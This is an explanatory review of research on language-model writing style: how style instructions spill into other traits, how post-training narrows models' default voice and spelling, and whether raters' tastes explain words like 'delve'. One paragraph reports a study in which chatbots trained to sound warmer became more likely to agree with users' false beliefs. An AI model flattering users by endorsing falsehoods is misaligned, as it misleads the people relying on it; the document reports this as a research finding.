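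The CASSE dataset contains 12,200 messages and was built from 200 opening messages, half from people asking an assistant for help and half from everyday conversations. GPT-5 mini and two small open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, answered them with and without an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response." For each of the 12 traits, another language model then compared an answer written to a style instruction with a neutral one and chose the one that showed more of the trait. The win rate is how often it chose the instructed answer, so 50% means the instruction made no difference to that trait.

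The instructions generally had the intended effect, but many also affected other traits. Answers written to be concise seemed more expert than neutral ones only 25.6% of the time, and more helpful only 23.2% of the time. Some effects did not hold in reverse. Models told to be expert also seemed more efficient, with a win rate of 66.0%, but models told to be efficient seemed less expert.

Cho and colleagues tried to repair five of the side effects that they considered unexpected. One method was to ask for both traits. The other was activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activity, as Kialy and colleagues did with slang. Here the direction was the average difference between the activity when the model selected an expert answer and when it selected a neutral one. For Llama 3, the win rates against neutral answers were:

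| Instruction | More concise | More expert |
|---|---|---|
| "concise" | 81% | 28% |
| "expert" | 48% | 71% |
| both words | 48% | 71% |
| "concise", with steering towards "expert" | 37% | 66% |

Both methods restored the impression of expertise, but the answers were no longer more concise than neutral ones. Asking for both traits had the same result as asking for "expert" alone.

Other pairs were easier to combine. When Qwen3 was asked to be both polite and efficient, its win rate rose from 44% to 64% for efficiency and from 70% to 98% for politeness. So adding a second word doesn't always weaken the effect of the first, and the difficulty of combining "concise" and "expert" may come from a conflict between those two traits.

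Steering is also unreliable for many traits. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that steering towards emoji worked very well in a Qwen model but not in a Llama model, while the reverse was true for words that imitate sounds. Steering tended to work best for traits already close to models' usual style. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control weakened as the requested behaviour became more specific, although it tested only one trait at a time.

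### Did the judge just prefer longer answers?

Qwen3-8B, a small model, judged these comparisons and had to choose a winner even if two answers seemed equally expert. A win rate therefore shows how often one answer won but not by how much. If the judge used length to break ties, a tiny preference could look like a large effect.

Length could explain much of the result for "concise". The concise answers were longer than the neutral ones less than 21% of the time, so a judge that always called the longer answer more expert would have given "concise" a win rate below 21% for expertise. That is not far from the 25.6% that Cho and colleagues found. But length can't explain everything, because "efficient" shortened answers about as consistently as "concise" did, yet its win rate for helpfulness was 33.8%, about ten points higher than that of "concise".

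Length may also be a real reason for the lower ratings. A two-sentence answer about quantum computing gives its author less room to show expertise than a full page, and a human reader might agree with the judge. Researchers could test this by having people compare concise answers with equally short ones requested without the word "concise". Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they used only short, artificial exchanges and no real users. They also found weak effects when GPT-5 mini answered requests for help, so developers using stronger models may have less to worry about.

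AI judges can also reward additions that readers don't need, such as the unsupported qualifications that models add when they revise research papers for reviewers. When Liao and colleagues had another model delete only those qualifications, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. Scores fell further when the deletions were longer, so part of the drop may reflect lost content. But two PhD students checked 60 such qualifications against the full papers, and both considered 36 redundant.

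### How much is "slightly"?

Users can try to limit a change with a word such as "slightly", as Chang and colleagues did in their prompts, but such words are also vague. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested ten of them on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in 6,620 runs. The model read that architects should spend "slightly" or "drastically" more time on innovation, then chose a number for the share of their time to spend on it.

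| Word | Typical share chosen |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| moderately | 45% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The model gave the same answer for the four weakest words. Its answer for "moderately" was lower, perhaps because it interpreted the word as advice to be moderate. Its answers for the other three words were between 50% and 70%.

When the prompt stated the current share, the word's effect depended on how much the share could still rise. If the architects spent little or no time on innovation, strong words typically led to a share about 40 percentage points higher than weak words did. If they already spent 75% of their time on it, all ten words typically led to 80%. At 89%, the model left the share unchanged for "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", but still raised it a little for "slightly".

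Tabach also reports that the starting share explained about ten times as much of the variation in the answers as the word did. Much of this is arithmetic, since any increase from 75% ends above 75%. The result at 75% is better evidence that the words lost their meaning, because the increase was the same size for all ten words.

The study covers one model and one kind of task, and people were not asked the same questions for comparison. Many people might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as synonyms. Tabach did not test a request without such a word, so 50% may be the model's usual answer to "more". If style works similarly, "slightly more formal" and "much more formal" could produce nearly the same letter from a draft that is already formal. The results would differ more with a chatty draft, which leaves more room for change.

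### Errors, or what the word implies?

A linked change is an error only if the user didn't want it. Someone who asks for a concise answer presumably accepts fewer examples. Someone who asks for a formal letter may expect longer words, and might be disappointed if the model removed the contractions but kept "a real pain".

Human writing gives some support to this view. Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, used a program to estimate the style of a million tweets. Formal language tended to appear with signs of a master's degree, and politeness with positive feelings. They then had GPT-2, an early language model, write text with different combinations of traits, and people rated from 1 to 5 how well the style matched the requested combination. Positive and polite text scored 3.11, while positive and impolite text scored 2.45.

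Readers may have disliked the unusual combination, or GPT-2 may have been bad at writing it. Kang and Hovy also warn that the tweets show correlations rather than causes. But if models learn links between traits from human writing, many users probably expect them too, and a model that avoided all of them would often sound odd.

This defence works only when the user leaves the other traits open. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, the prompt specified which traits should change and told the model to leave the rest alone. A user who asks for text that is more formal but easier to read has ruled out the usual link between those traits, and models did worse on such requests. Ordinary documents can need this combination. A government letter about benefits, for example, should be formal enough to be official but still easy to read for the people who depend on it.

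Traits may also be linked differently in a model's writing than in human writing. Several of the four traits tended to rise together in the source texts that Chang and colleagues used. When they checked whether the small Llama model simply carried this pattern over, many of the correlations in the model's changes were reversed after accounting for the source text and the instruction. They describe the check as preliminary, but it suggests that the model adds some links of its own.

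Some side effects are probably not what anyone expects when asking for a trait. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. A person who wants a friendly answer about a medicine still wants the right dose. But these chatbots were trained to sound warmer, and asking for warmth in a single conversation might do less harm.

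A single request can also bring both changes that an author would probably welcome and changes they would not. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, only to polish paragraphs from research papers, it added no more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained. When they asked it to address a reviewer's likely concerns, it added many and also withdrew some of the papers' claims. Two students checked 58 of the claims and agreed that 20 of the model's changes affected claims that the papers overstated or contradicted. They considered all 20 changes justified. But the model also withdrew a claim that the paper's data supported, writing that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

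Asking for a "formal" letter may produce longer sentences, which could suit a solicitor but leave a tenant unable to check the letter. Researchers therefore need to know what each user meant before they can count such a change as a side effect.

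## Does the default style come from the training text or from later training?

An assistant's default style could be whatever style is most common in its pretraining text, or post-training could have introduced it. One way to find out is to measure the same trait in the training text and in the model's output, ideally both before and after post-training. Formality is a poor choice because it combines many features and the formulas for measuring it are crude. Spelling is much easier to measure, since a program can count variants such as "color" and "colour" that mean the same thing.

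### Counting "color" and "colour"

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, followed the choice between American and British English from the training text to the output. They compiled 1,813 word pairs from language references and online lists. Of these, 1,538 differ in spelling, such as "organize" and "organise", and 275 are different words, such as "elevator" and "lift". For each pair:

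American share = uses of the American form ÷ uses of either form

Word pairs miss differences in phrasing, such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend", so Nayeem and Rafiei also designed a score for whole texts. A program splits a text into overlapping phrases of two to five words and discards any that contain names or consist only of words like "of the". It then looks up how often each phrase appears in American books (A) and in British books (B). Each phrase counts towards the variety that uses it more:

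Weight of a phrase = |log₂(A ÷ B)| × |A − B| ÷ (A + B)

American score = total weight of the American phrases ÷ total weight of all phrases

A phrase that is eight times as common in British books has a weight of 3 × 7/9 = 2.33, and one that is twice as common in American books has a weight of 1 × 1/3 = 0.33. A text with only these two phrases has an American score of 0.33 ÷ 2.67 = 0.125, so the program labels it British. Phrases that contain a word from the list count one and a half times as much. In a test on 1,500 news passages, half from the BBC and half from HuffPost, the program labelled 93% correctly. These outlets also differ in topics and house style, so the score may be less accurate on other texts.

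All six pretraining collections that Nayeem and Rafiei examined lean American:

| Collection | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary | Documents labelled American |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (novels) | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
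| Dolma (mixed) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

American spellings are also more common in all 21 of the public post-training datasets. Of the 28.9 million uses of the listed words in these datasets, 76.17% are American. The share is 80.94% in the preference, reward and safety data. That figure doesn't show that raters prefer American spelling, because it doesn't compare the answers they chose with the ones they rejected.

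Post-training data may be somewhat more American than pretraining text. The 21 post-training datasets are 88.6% American for spelling and 76.2% for vocabulary, higher than any of the six pretraining collections. These figures are averages over word pairs, which seems to be how Nayeem and Rafiei calculated the pretraining shares. The difference is possibly because language models wrote much of the post-training data, so one model's American lean could pass to the next. WizardLM Evol-Instruct, which a model generated, is the most American dataset at 89.7%, while Dolly, written by employees of the software company Databricks, is the least at 65.3%. But the OpenAssistant conversations, which volunteers wrote, are 83.1% American.

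### Is the output more American than the data?

A model's tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens, and common words tend to need fewer of them. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs 4.5% more tokens for the British spellings than for the American ones and 16.3% more for the British vocabulary. British spellings are often a letter or two longer, which probably explains part of the difference. A company can also inherit these patterns by reusing another company's tokenizer. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but it splits every listed word exactly as GPT-4 does because its tokenizer derives from an OpenAI one.

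Nayeem and Rafiei next tested how strongly models expect each form. They gave five pairs of models, each before and after post-training, sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", and calculated a prediction cost:

Cost per token = −ln(probability of the sentence) ÷ number of tokens

To keep the comparison fair, they used only spelling pairs for which both sentences had the same number of tokens. British spellings cost more in all ten models:

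| Model family | Extra cost before post-training | Extra cost after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM 2 | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 | 0.303 | 0.420 |

Llama's figures imply that the American version of a six-token sentence was about three times as probable as the British one before post-training and about five times as probable afterwards. In every model family, at least half of the final gap existed before post-training. The increase might come from the American lean of the post-training data, or from a general rise in confidence, which would widen the gap even if post-training taught the model nothing about spelling. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim to have isolated the cause, since that would require retraining models on rebalanced data.

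Finally, they had ten models answer 600 questions in about 50 words each. Half were search queries with encyclopedic answers, and half came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The prompt asked for either "English" or "British English". The table shows the percentage of answers labelled American for five of the models:

| Model | Search queries, "English" | Search queries, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
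|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| StableLM 2 | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

When the prompt asked only for English, between 66% and 79% of each model's answers were labelled American. On the same score, the range for documents in the pretraining collections was 72% to 80%. American English is therefore the usual default, as Nayeem and Rafiei conclude, but the models don't seem to exaggerate the imbalance in the data. The comparison is rough because the documents cover other subjects and are often much longer than 50 words. Companies such as OpenAI also don't publish their training text, so the six collections are only a stand-in for it.

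Asking for British English reduced the American share but never came close to eliminating it. Some of the remainder may be measurement error. A 50-word answer about volcanoes may contain nothing a British reader would change, and in that case its label depends on small differences in how often books use a phrase. Measurement error can't easily explain the result for StableLM 2, whose answers barely changed. It is a very small model and may have failed to follow the instruction.

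However, a model's preference for "color" doesn't show how it interprets "formal". A model can write a stiff letter or a chatty one in American spelling, and these results don't show which it would write for the tenant with the broken boiler. Post-training may also change spelling less than other features of style, since an answer is equally helpful with "color" or "colour". It is more likely to change length, headings and tone, because they affect how useful an answer seems.

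### How post-training can change the proportions

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give a formula that shows how the two influences combine. It applies to training that rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier self. For a choice between two answers, the ideal result of such training is:

Odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × difference in reward)

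The starting odds come largely from the pretraining text, and the rewards come from post-training. The number β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker.

Suppose a model writes in American English 74% of the time, or odds of about 2.8 to 1. If the rewards are the same for both varieties, the share stays at 74%. If the reward for American English is 0.1 higher, the share rises to 89% when β is 10 and to 99.8% when β is 50. A slight difference in reward can therefore make a common habit nearly universal, and a large enough difference can make a rare habit common. The spelling results are roughly what the formula predicts when spelling doesn't affect the rewards.

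Other traits change much more. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models continue the openings of news articles, essays, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, before and after post-training. They kept only continuations of about the same length as the human one. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 9.2% of continuations from models before post-training and 98.5% of those from post-trained models. Developers design such detectors to recognize the output of assistants, so the gap shows that post-training leaves a distinctive style, but not which traits make it distinctive.

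A second measure, from Anand and colleagues, doesn't depend on detectors. For each word, they found the longest phrase starting there that also appears in a huge collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of text, these matches were longest in human writing, shorter in the output of models without post-training, and shortest in the output of post-trained models. If an assistant's default were just the most common style in the training text, post-training should not have moved the output further from that text.

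This fits the comparison by Milička and colleagues, in which a Llama model without post-training came closest to the human continuations. The effect may extend beyond prose. Binz, Akata and colleagues found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) that post-trained models predict people's responses in psychology experiments less well than the models they came from.

### Which stage makes the answers more alike?

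Post-training often has three stages, in which the model learns from example answers, then from preference data, then from tasks that a program can score. The second stage often uses direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more probable without a separate reward model. Most companies release only the finished model, so researchers who want to compare the stages rely heavily on OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that includes a saved copy from each stage.

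Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two lines of a small Olmo 3 model, "Think", which reasons at length before it answers, and "Instruct", which answers directly. Across 15 tasks, they had each saved copy of the model answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the original model's variety remained after each stage.

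| Stage completed | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 38% | 62% |
| Preference training | 34% | 39% |
| Scored tasks | 38% | 34% |

In the Think line, almost all of the loss occurred during training on example answers written by two other language models. Instruct began as the copy of Think that had completed this first stage, and training on new example answers from a wider range of sources raised its variety from 38% to 62%. Preference training then removed nearly all of that gain. A third group of models skipped the first two stages, went straight to scored tasks, and kept 93% of the original variety on average. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that when variety disappears depends on the training data as well as the method.

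The effect of each training stage may also depend on model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many ways a model's text could plausibly continue at each point, using two models from the earlier OLMo 2 family. The smaller model lost 42.3% of this breadth with training on example answers and 20.5% with preference training, while the larger model lost 14.9% and 25.6%.

These losses are mostly in content. Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of wording held steady or rose while the answers became more alike in meaning. When the Think model wrote stories, its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so sixteen stories could tell much the same tale in different words.

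The evidence on style comes from fiction. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off published stories at various points and had four saved copies of a larger OLMo model continue them. They represented the style of each continuation as a list of 768 numbers from a program designed to ignore content. They then measured how far the model's styles were from those of the human continuations and how widely they varied from story to story. These are the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*:

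| | Distance from human style | Variation between stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After example answers | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After scored tasks | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Before it was trained on example answers, the model's style varied six times as much as people's, and 47% of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with about 20% of human ones. Training on example answers brought the variation close to the human level but moved the styles themselves further from human ones. Preference training then cut the variation to about half the human level. By the end, 7.5% of the model's sentences expressed conflict, and the share of emotionally neutral sentences had risen from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in human writing.

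The first step in the table is harder to interpret than the second because the prompts changed along with the training. The model without post-training received only the story so far, while the other three copies received it in a chat with an instruction to continue. Some of the change between the first two rows could therefore come from the prompts. Those three copies all received the same prompts, so the effect of preference training is clearer.

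Li and colleagues also used stories from a free publishing website and stories that recruited writers produced in workshops. On a squared measure of distance, the human styles from different sources were up to 0.61 apart. After the last stage of training, the model's continuations for the three sources were at most 0.01 apart, so its continuation of a New Yorker story was almost indistinguishable in style from its continuation of an amateur one. An assistant that treats letters the same way would mostly disregard the register of a draft, as the models in van Nuenen's experiment seemed to.

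Li and colleagues can't say which part of the training data is responsible. They cite a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traces one habit, reusing the same names, settings and professions in stories, to preference data rather than pretraining text. Those preferences may reflect the tastes of the raters, or of the AI models that sometimes replace them.

### Can the model still write another way when asked?

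A strong default matters less if users can easily override it. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model to favour one kind of answer also makes it worse at giving another kind on request. Their questions concerned cultural values rather than style, and each described an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side, with a separate training run for each side of six such contrasts.

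The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, which the training had left out. At first, they could still answer from the other side when told to, but with more training they increasingly gave the trained answer whatever the instruction. This happened whether they were trained on example answers or on preferences. The models also came to favour the trained side when they answered in their own words, although there they took longer to lose the ability to argue for the other side.

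Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were refusing to follow the instruction or no longer understood it. They described one side and asked which of two answers matched it. On most of the questions where steering had failed, the models also chose the wrong answer here. Extra training on only these matching questions restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. A developer might be able to keep a default and still offer the alternatives.

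The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, whereas companies combine many goals, so companies' assistants may lose much less. The models that Nayeem and Rafiei tested could mostly still shift towards British English when asked. But if style works like the cultural questions, a model trained hard on one idea of a formal letter could become worse at recognizing other kinds, and a more detailed request might not help.

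### A study that found no significant rise

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that post-training is not the cause of the "AI voice". He counted 24 traits in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". For each trait, he divided the model's rate by the rate in a large sample of human text, so a ratio of 1 means that the two are equal. The average of the 24 ratios is the model's overall score. Four comparisons set a model without post-training beside a post-trained one:

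| Model | Score before | Score after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these p-values is that low. But the score more than doubled in three of the four comparisons, and for OLMo it rose thirteenfold. The test is probably not suited to the data, since it didn't find even the thirteenfold rise significant.

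The likely problem is that one trait dominates the average. Headings are extremely rare in the human text used for OLMo, so dividing by their rate gives an enormous ratio. The post-trained OLMo model used them about 2,100 times as often, and this one trait makes up about 84% of its score. Mahapatra doesn't name the test behind the p-values, but a t-test across the 24 traits would give values like these. It divides the average change by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain that average is. If one trait rises by X and the other 23 stay the same:

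Average change = X ÷ 24

Standard error = (X ÷ √24) ÷ √24 = X ÷ 24

t = average change ÷ standard error = 1

With 24 traits, a t of 1 gives a p-value of about 0.33, whether X is 10 or 10,000. A larger rise in headings increases the average and its uncertainty by the same factor, so the average can never become significant.

Combining the four comparisons doesn't solve the problem. The paper gives an overall p-value of 0.47, which equals the average of the four separate ones, but averaging p-values is not a valid test. A sign test uses only whether each score rose or fell. With four comparisons, its p-value can't go below 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so even four rises out of four would not have been significant. The Mistral comparison is also flawed, because the model without post-training is version 0.3 and the post-trained one is version 0.2.

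The study therefore couldn't reliably have detected a rise, and its result is compatible with a large one. With 1,000 outputs from each model, a better analysis would compare each trait separately across outputs. It could also use the logarithm of the ratios, so that headings don't outweigh everything else.

Mahapatra's explanation for the AI voice deserves more weight than the test. People mostly ask assistants to explain things, and explanatory documents have more headings and lists than text in general, so a model that has learned from its training text what an explanation looks like will use more of them than the average human text does. All four models without post-training had scores well above 1, and Llama 3.1 used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human text did. This supports the idea that some of the style comes from the training text and the kind of request. But all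 of Mahapatra's prompts asked for analytical essays, such as one on the benefits and drawbacks of remote work, and he compared the results with human text of every kind. Human essays on the same topics would be a fairer comparison.

Studies of open models may also miss what companies do in their own post-training. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin construction equivalent to "not X, but Y", a habit that many readers associate with AI. Human writers used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times. Ten of twelve small open models used it less than 0.5 times, although most of the twelve had had some post-training. The commercial models may also differ in size and pretraining text, so their post-training isn't the only possible cause. The companies could check by running the same count on their own models before and after each stage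 of post-training.

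## Do the tastes of human raters explain the default?

The preference data for early assistants came mostly from people, so the default style might be the raters' idea of good writing. Raters come from particular countries, age groups and schools. If many of them learned that educated writers say "underscores" rather than "shows", they would pick answers with "underscores" slightly more often. Training would then strengthen that preference, and a user on another continent who asked for a "formal" letter would get the raters' version of formality. Olang's account of Kenyan exam compositions shows that schools do teach such standards.

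Raters' tastes explain the default only if they differ from other people's tastes. Perhaps readers anywhere would make the same choices if they had to compare two unfamiliar texts quickly. In that case the default comes from the rating task, and a company that hired different raters would end up with much the same model.

### What companies disclose about their raters

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba published about their models up to August 2025. Only two papers, both from 2022, describe the raters' backgrounds in any detail. One is OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which relied on about 40 contractors. The other describes the work behind Anthropic's first Claude model.

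| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 53% Southeast Asian, 17% American | all based in the US, 68% White |
| Age | 75% under 35 | about 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Education | 90% with an undergraduate or master's degree | more than 70% with such a degree |
| Selection | partly by agreement with the researchers | no filter for agreement |

OpenAI preferred contractors whose rankings matched those of its own staff, so InstructGPT may have learned the researchers' taste through the raters. Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" meant.

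Later documents contain much less. Meta tested candidates for Llama 2 on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, but did not publish how many it hired or where they lived. (It may have tested only the people who wrote example answers.) Google mentions considering gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects. Chalkidis found nothing on the subject from Alibaba, and no newer demographic figures from OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies have also become more secretive in general. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average was 40 out of 100, a significant decline from the year before according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

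Wangari and Vaidyanathan's *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* describes a map of outsourced data workers in 39 African countries and says that some intermediary firms did not fully comply with legal requests for worker data. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) reports hundreds, sometimes thousands, of advertisements in South Africa for "AI tutors" and similar jobs. Companies clearly recruit in Africa, but data work includes many tasks besides comparing answers, and neither journalistic report establishes how much of any model's preference data came from there.

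People also do less of the rating than they used to. Anthropic has long had models judge answers against written principles, and Meta said that most of its later training data for Llama 3 was model-generated. Models trained in these ways could retain a taste that human raters had in 2022, even after those raters are no longer involved.

### Where does "delve" come from?

In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that ChatGPT uses "delve" so often because the people who rate its answers speak varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, in which the word is more common.

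GPT-3.5 does overuse certain words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) counted words in PubMed, a large archive of biomedical abstracts. "Delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024. When they had GPT-3.5 write abstracts from short summaries, it used "delves" 183 times per million words. They found 21 words, including "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing", that GPT-3.5 overused and that had suddenly become common in abstracts for no obvious scientific reason.

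To test Hern's suggestion, they looked up these words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different countries. The words weren't especially common in any of the varieties they checked. This is weak evidence against his suggestion, because most of the collections contain only about a million words. A word as rare as "delve" would turn up once or twice in a collection that size, so even a threefold difference between Nigerian and British English would be easy to miss.

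The dialect explanation also doesn't easily account for a change between model versions. GPT-4o mini used "delves" only 23 times per million words but "underscores" 1,049 times, up from 60 in GPT-3.5. The raters' dialect is unlikely to have changed that fast. OpenAI may have hired different raters or acted against "delve" after people started joking about it, and Juzek and Ward add that raters may have grown tired of the word.

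### Do raters choose the overused words?

Juzek and Ward then tried to observe the preference directly. They showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. The participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the result was not statistically significant. In half of the pairs, the abstract with the words had "delve" in its first sentence, and in those pairs people chose the version without them about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the words about 52% of the time, which could easily be chance.

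The researchers suspect that participants had already learned to associate "delve" with AI. They also blame their method, which required GPT-3.5 to include the words even where they didn't fit. An abstract is worse if it says "surpasses" when nothing in it surpasses anything else. The study was also small, with only about 300 ratings for each kind of pair, so sampling error alone moves the percentage by about three points in either direction.

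*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), their second study, has a better design. They first had a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts with and without post-training, and compared the words the two versions used. With post-training, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the other version did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

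Next, they had the post-trained model write hundreds of versions of each abstract and selected 30 pairs of nearly equal length. One version in each pair had many of the words that post-training had made more common, and the other had few. This time they recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers technology companies often hire. Almost half failed the attention checks, answered too fast or completed too few items. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of those words 52.4% of the time.

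Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but the statistics are less secure than they look. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person gave about 19. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and report a p-value below 0.001. But that p-value tests whether the share is above zero, when the question is whether it is above 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of 0.524 ÷ 33.2 = 0.016, so the relevant test is:

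z = (0.524 − 0.5) ÷ 0.016 = 1.5

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13. A slight preference is still plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

A slight preference could be enough. Reward models usually assume that the odds of choosing one answer over another equal e raised to the difference in their rewards, so a 52.4% choice corresponds to a difference of:

ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476) = 0.096

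Under the formula from Dierking and colleagues, even a reward difference this small can make a common habit nearly universal if training lets the model move far enough from its starting point. Raters could therefore give a model a strong habit without noticing that they had a preference.

The results for individual words fit this explanation less well. "Nuanced" increased more than any other word, about 84-fold, yet people chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and think the word may have put people off, as "delve" seemed to in India. They had removed "delve" from the second experiment because of its reputation, so neither experiment explains the most famous example.

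### The raters' background or the rating task?

Both experiments recruited only in the regions that the hypothesis is about, so if people in Lagos choose the wordier abstract 52.4% of the time, people in Leeds might too. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and list age, region, dialect and the task itself as possible causes of the preference. Age might matter because raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The task might matter because someone skimming a text about an unfamiliar subject may take certain words as a sign of quality, since the words are quicker to judge than the content.

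Experts seem to have used a similar shortcut. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) examines 124,000 reviews for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In 2018–2020, submissions with unusually complex general vocabulary scored 0.075 standard deviations higher than those with typical vocabulary. By 2023–2025, the advantage had shrunk to 0.002. A fixed automatic rater rewarded such vocabulary about equally in both periods, which suggests that the reviewers changed rather than the papers. The reviewers were not crowdworkers, so a taste for elaborate words doesn't require a particular kind of schooling. The change in their taste also fits what happened in India with "delve", which may have lost its prestige once people associated it with AI.

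Some ratings may not express a stable taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked for one. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments of style could be more or less stable than judgments of harm, but raters have to choose between two abstracts even when they have no opinion about them.

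A regional dialect also doesn't easily explain models' habits in other languages. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini finish 100,000 news sentences per language. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 of them, compared with 16 for the human writers. Verbs with that meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Estonian and Turkish. Juzek suggests that preferences learned from mostly English feedback may spread to words with similar meanings in other languages. If so, the original preference could still have been regional, but it could equally have come from the task.

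He also compared models from different companies. The ranking of overused English words was very similar for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku (a correlation of 0.85) and less similar for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini (0.46). In 2022, OpenAI's raters were mostly Southeast Asian and Anthropic's all lived in the United States, so if raters' backgrounds were decisive, one might expect GPT and Claude to overuse different words. Their similarity is weak evidence against this explanation, because nobody outside the companies knows who rated the later models' answers, and models can also pick up habits from one another's text.

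### Do different groups judge style differently?

The background explanation can only work if people from different groups disagree about style. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) provides some of the best data on this. For its dataset, POPQUORN, 506 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and race rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails from 1 to 5. Some emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron, and the rest were versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite.

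| Comparison | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Black raters and White raters | +0.13 |
| Women and men | −0.04 |
| Raters aged 30–34 and the youngest raters | +0.08 |
| Raters aged 50–54 and the youngest raters | +0.31 |
| College graduates and people who finished only high school | −0.15 |
| Rewritten emails and original emails | +0.8 |

Groups do differ, but most of the gaps are small compared with the effect of rewriting an email and with the disagreement between individuals. Agreement among the raters was 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. If ratings vary by about one point around the average, which is a guess, two people who read the same email would typically differ by 0.8 or 0.9 points. Knowing that one of them is a woman or a graduate would barely help predict who gave the higher rating.

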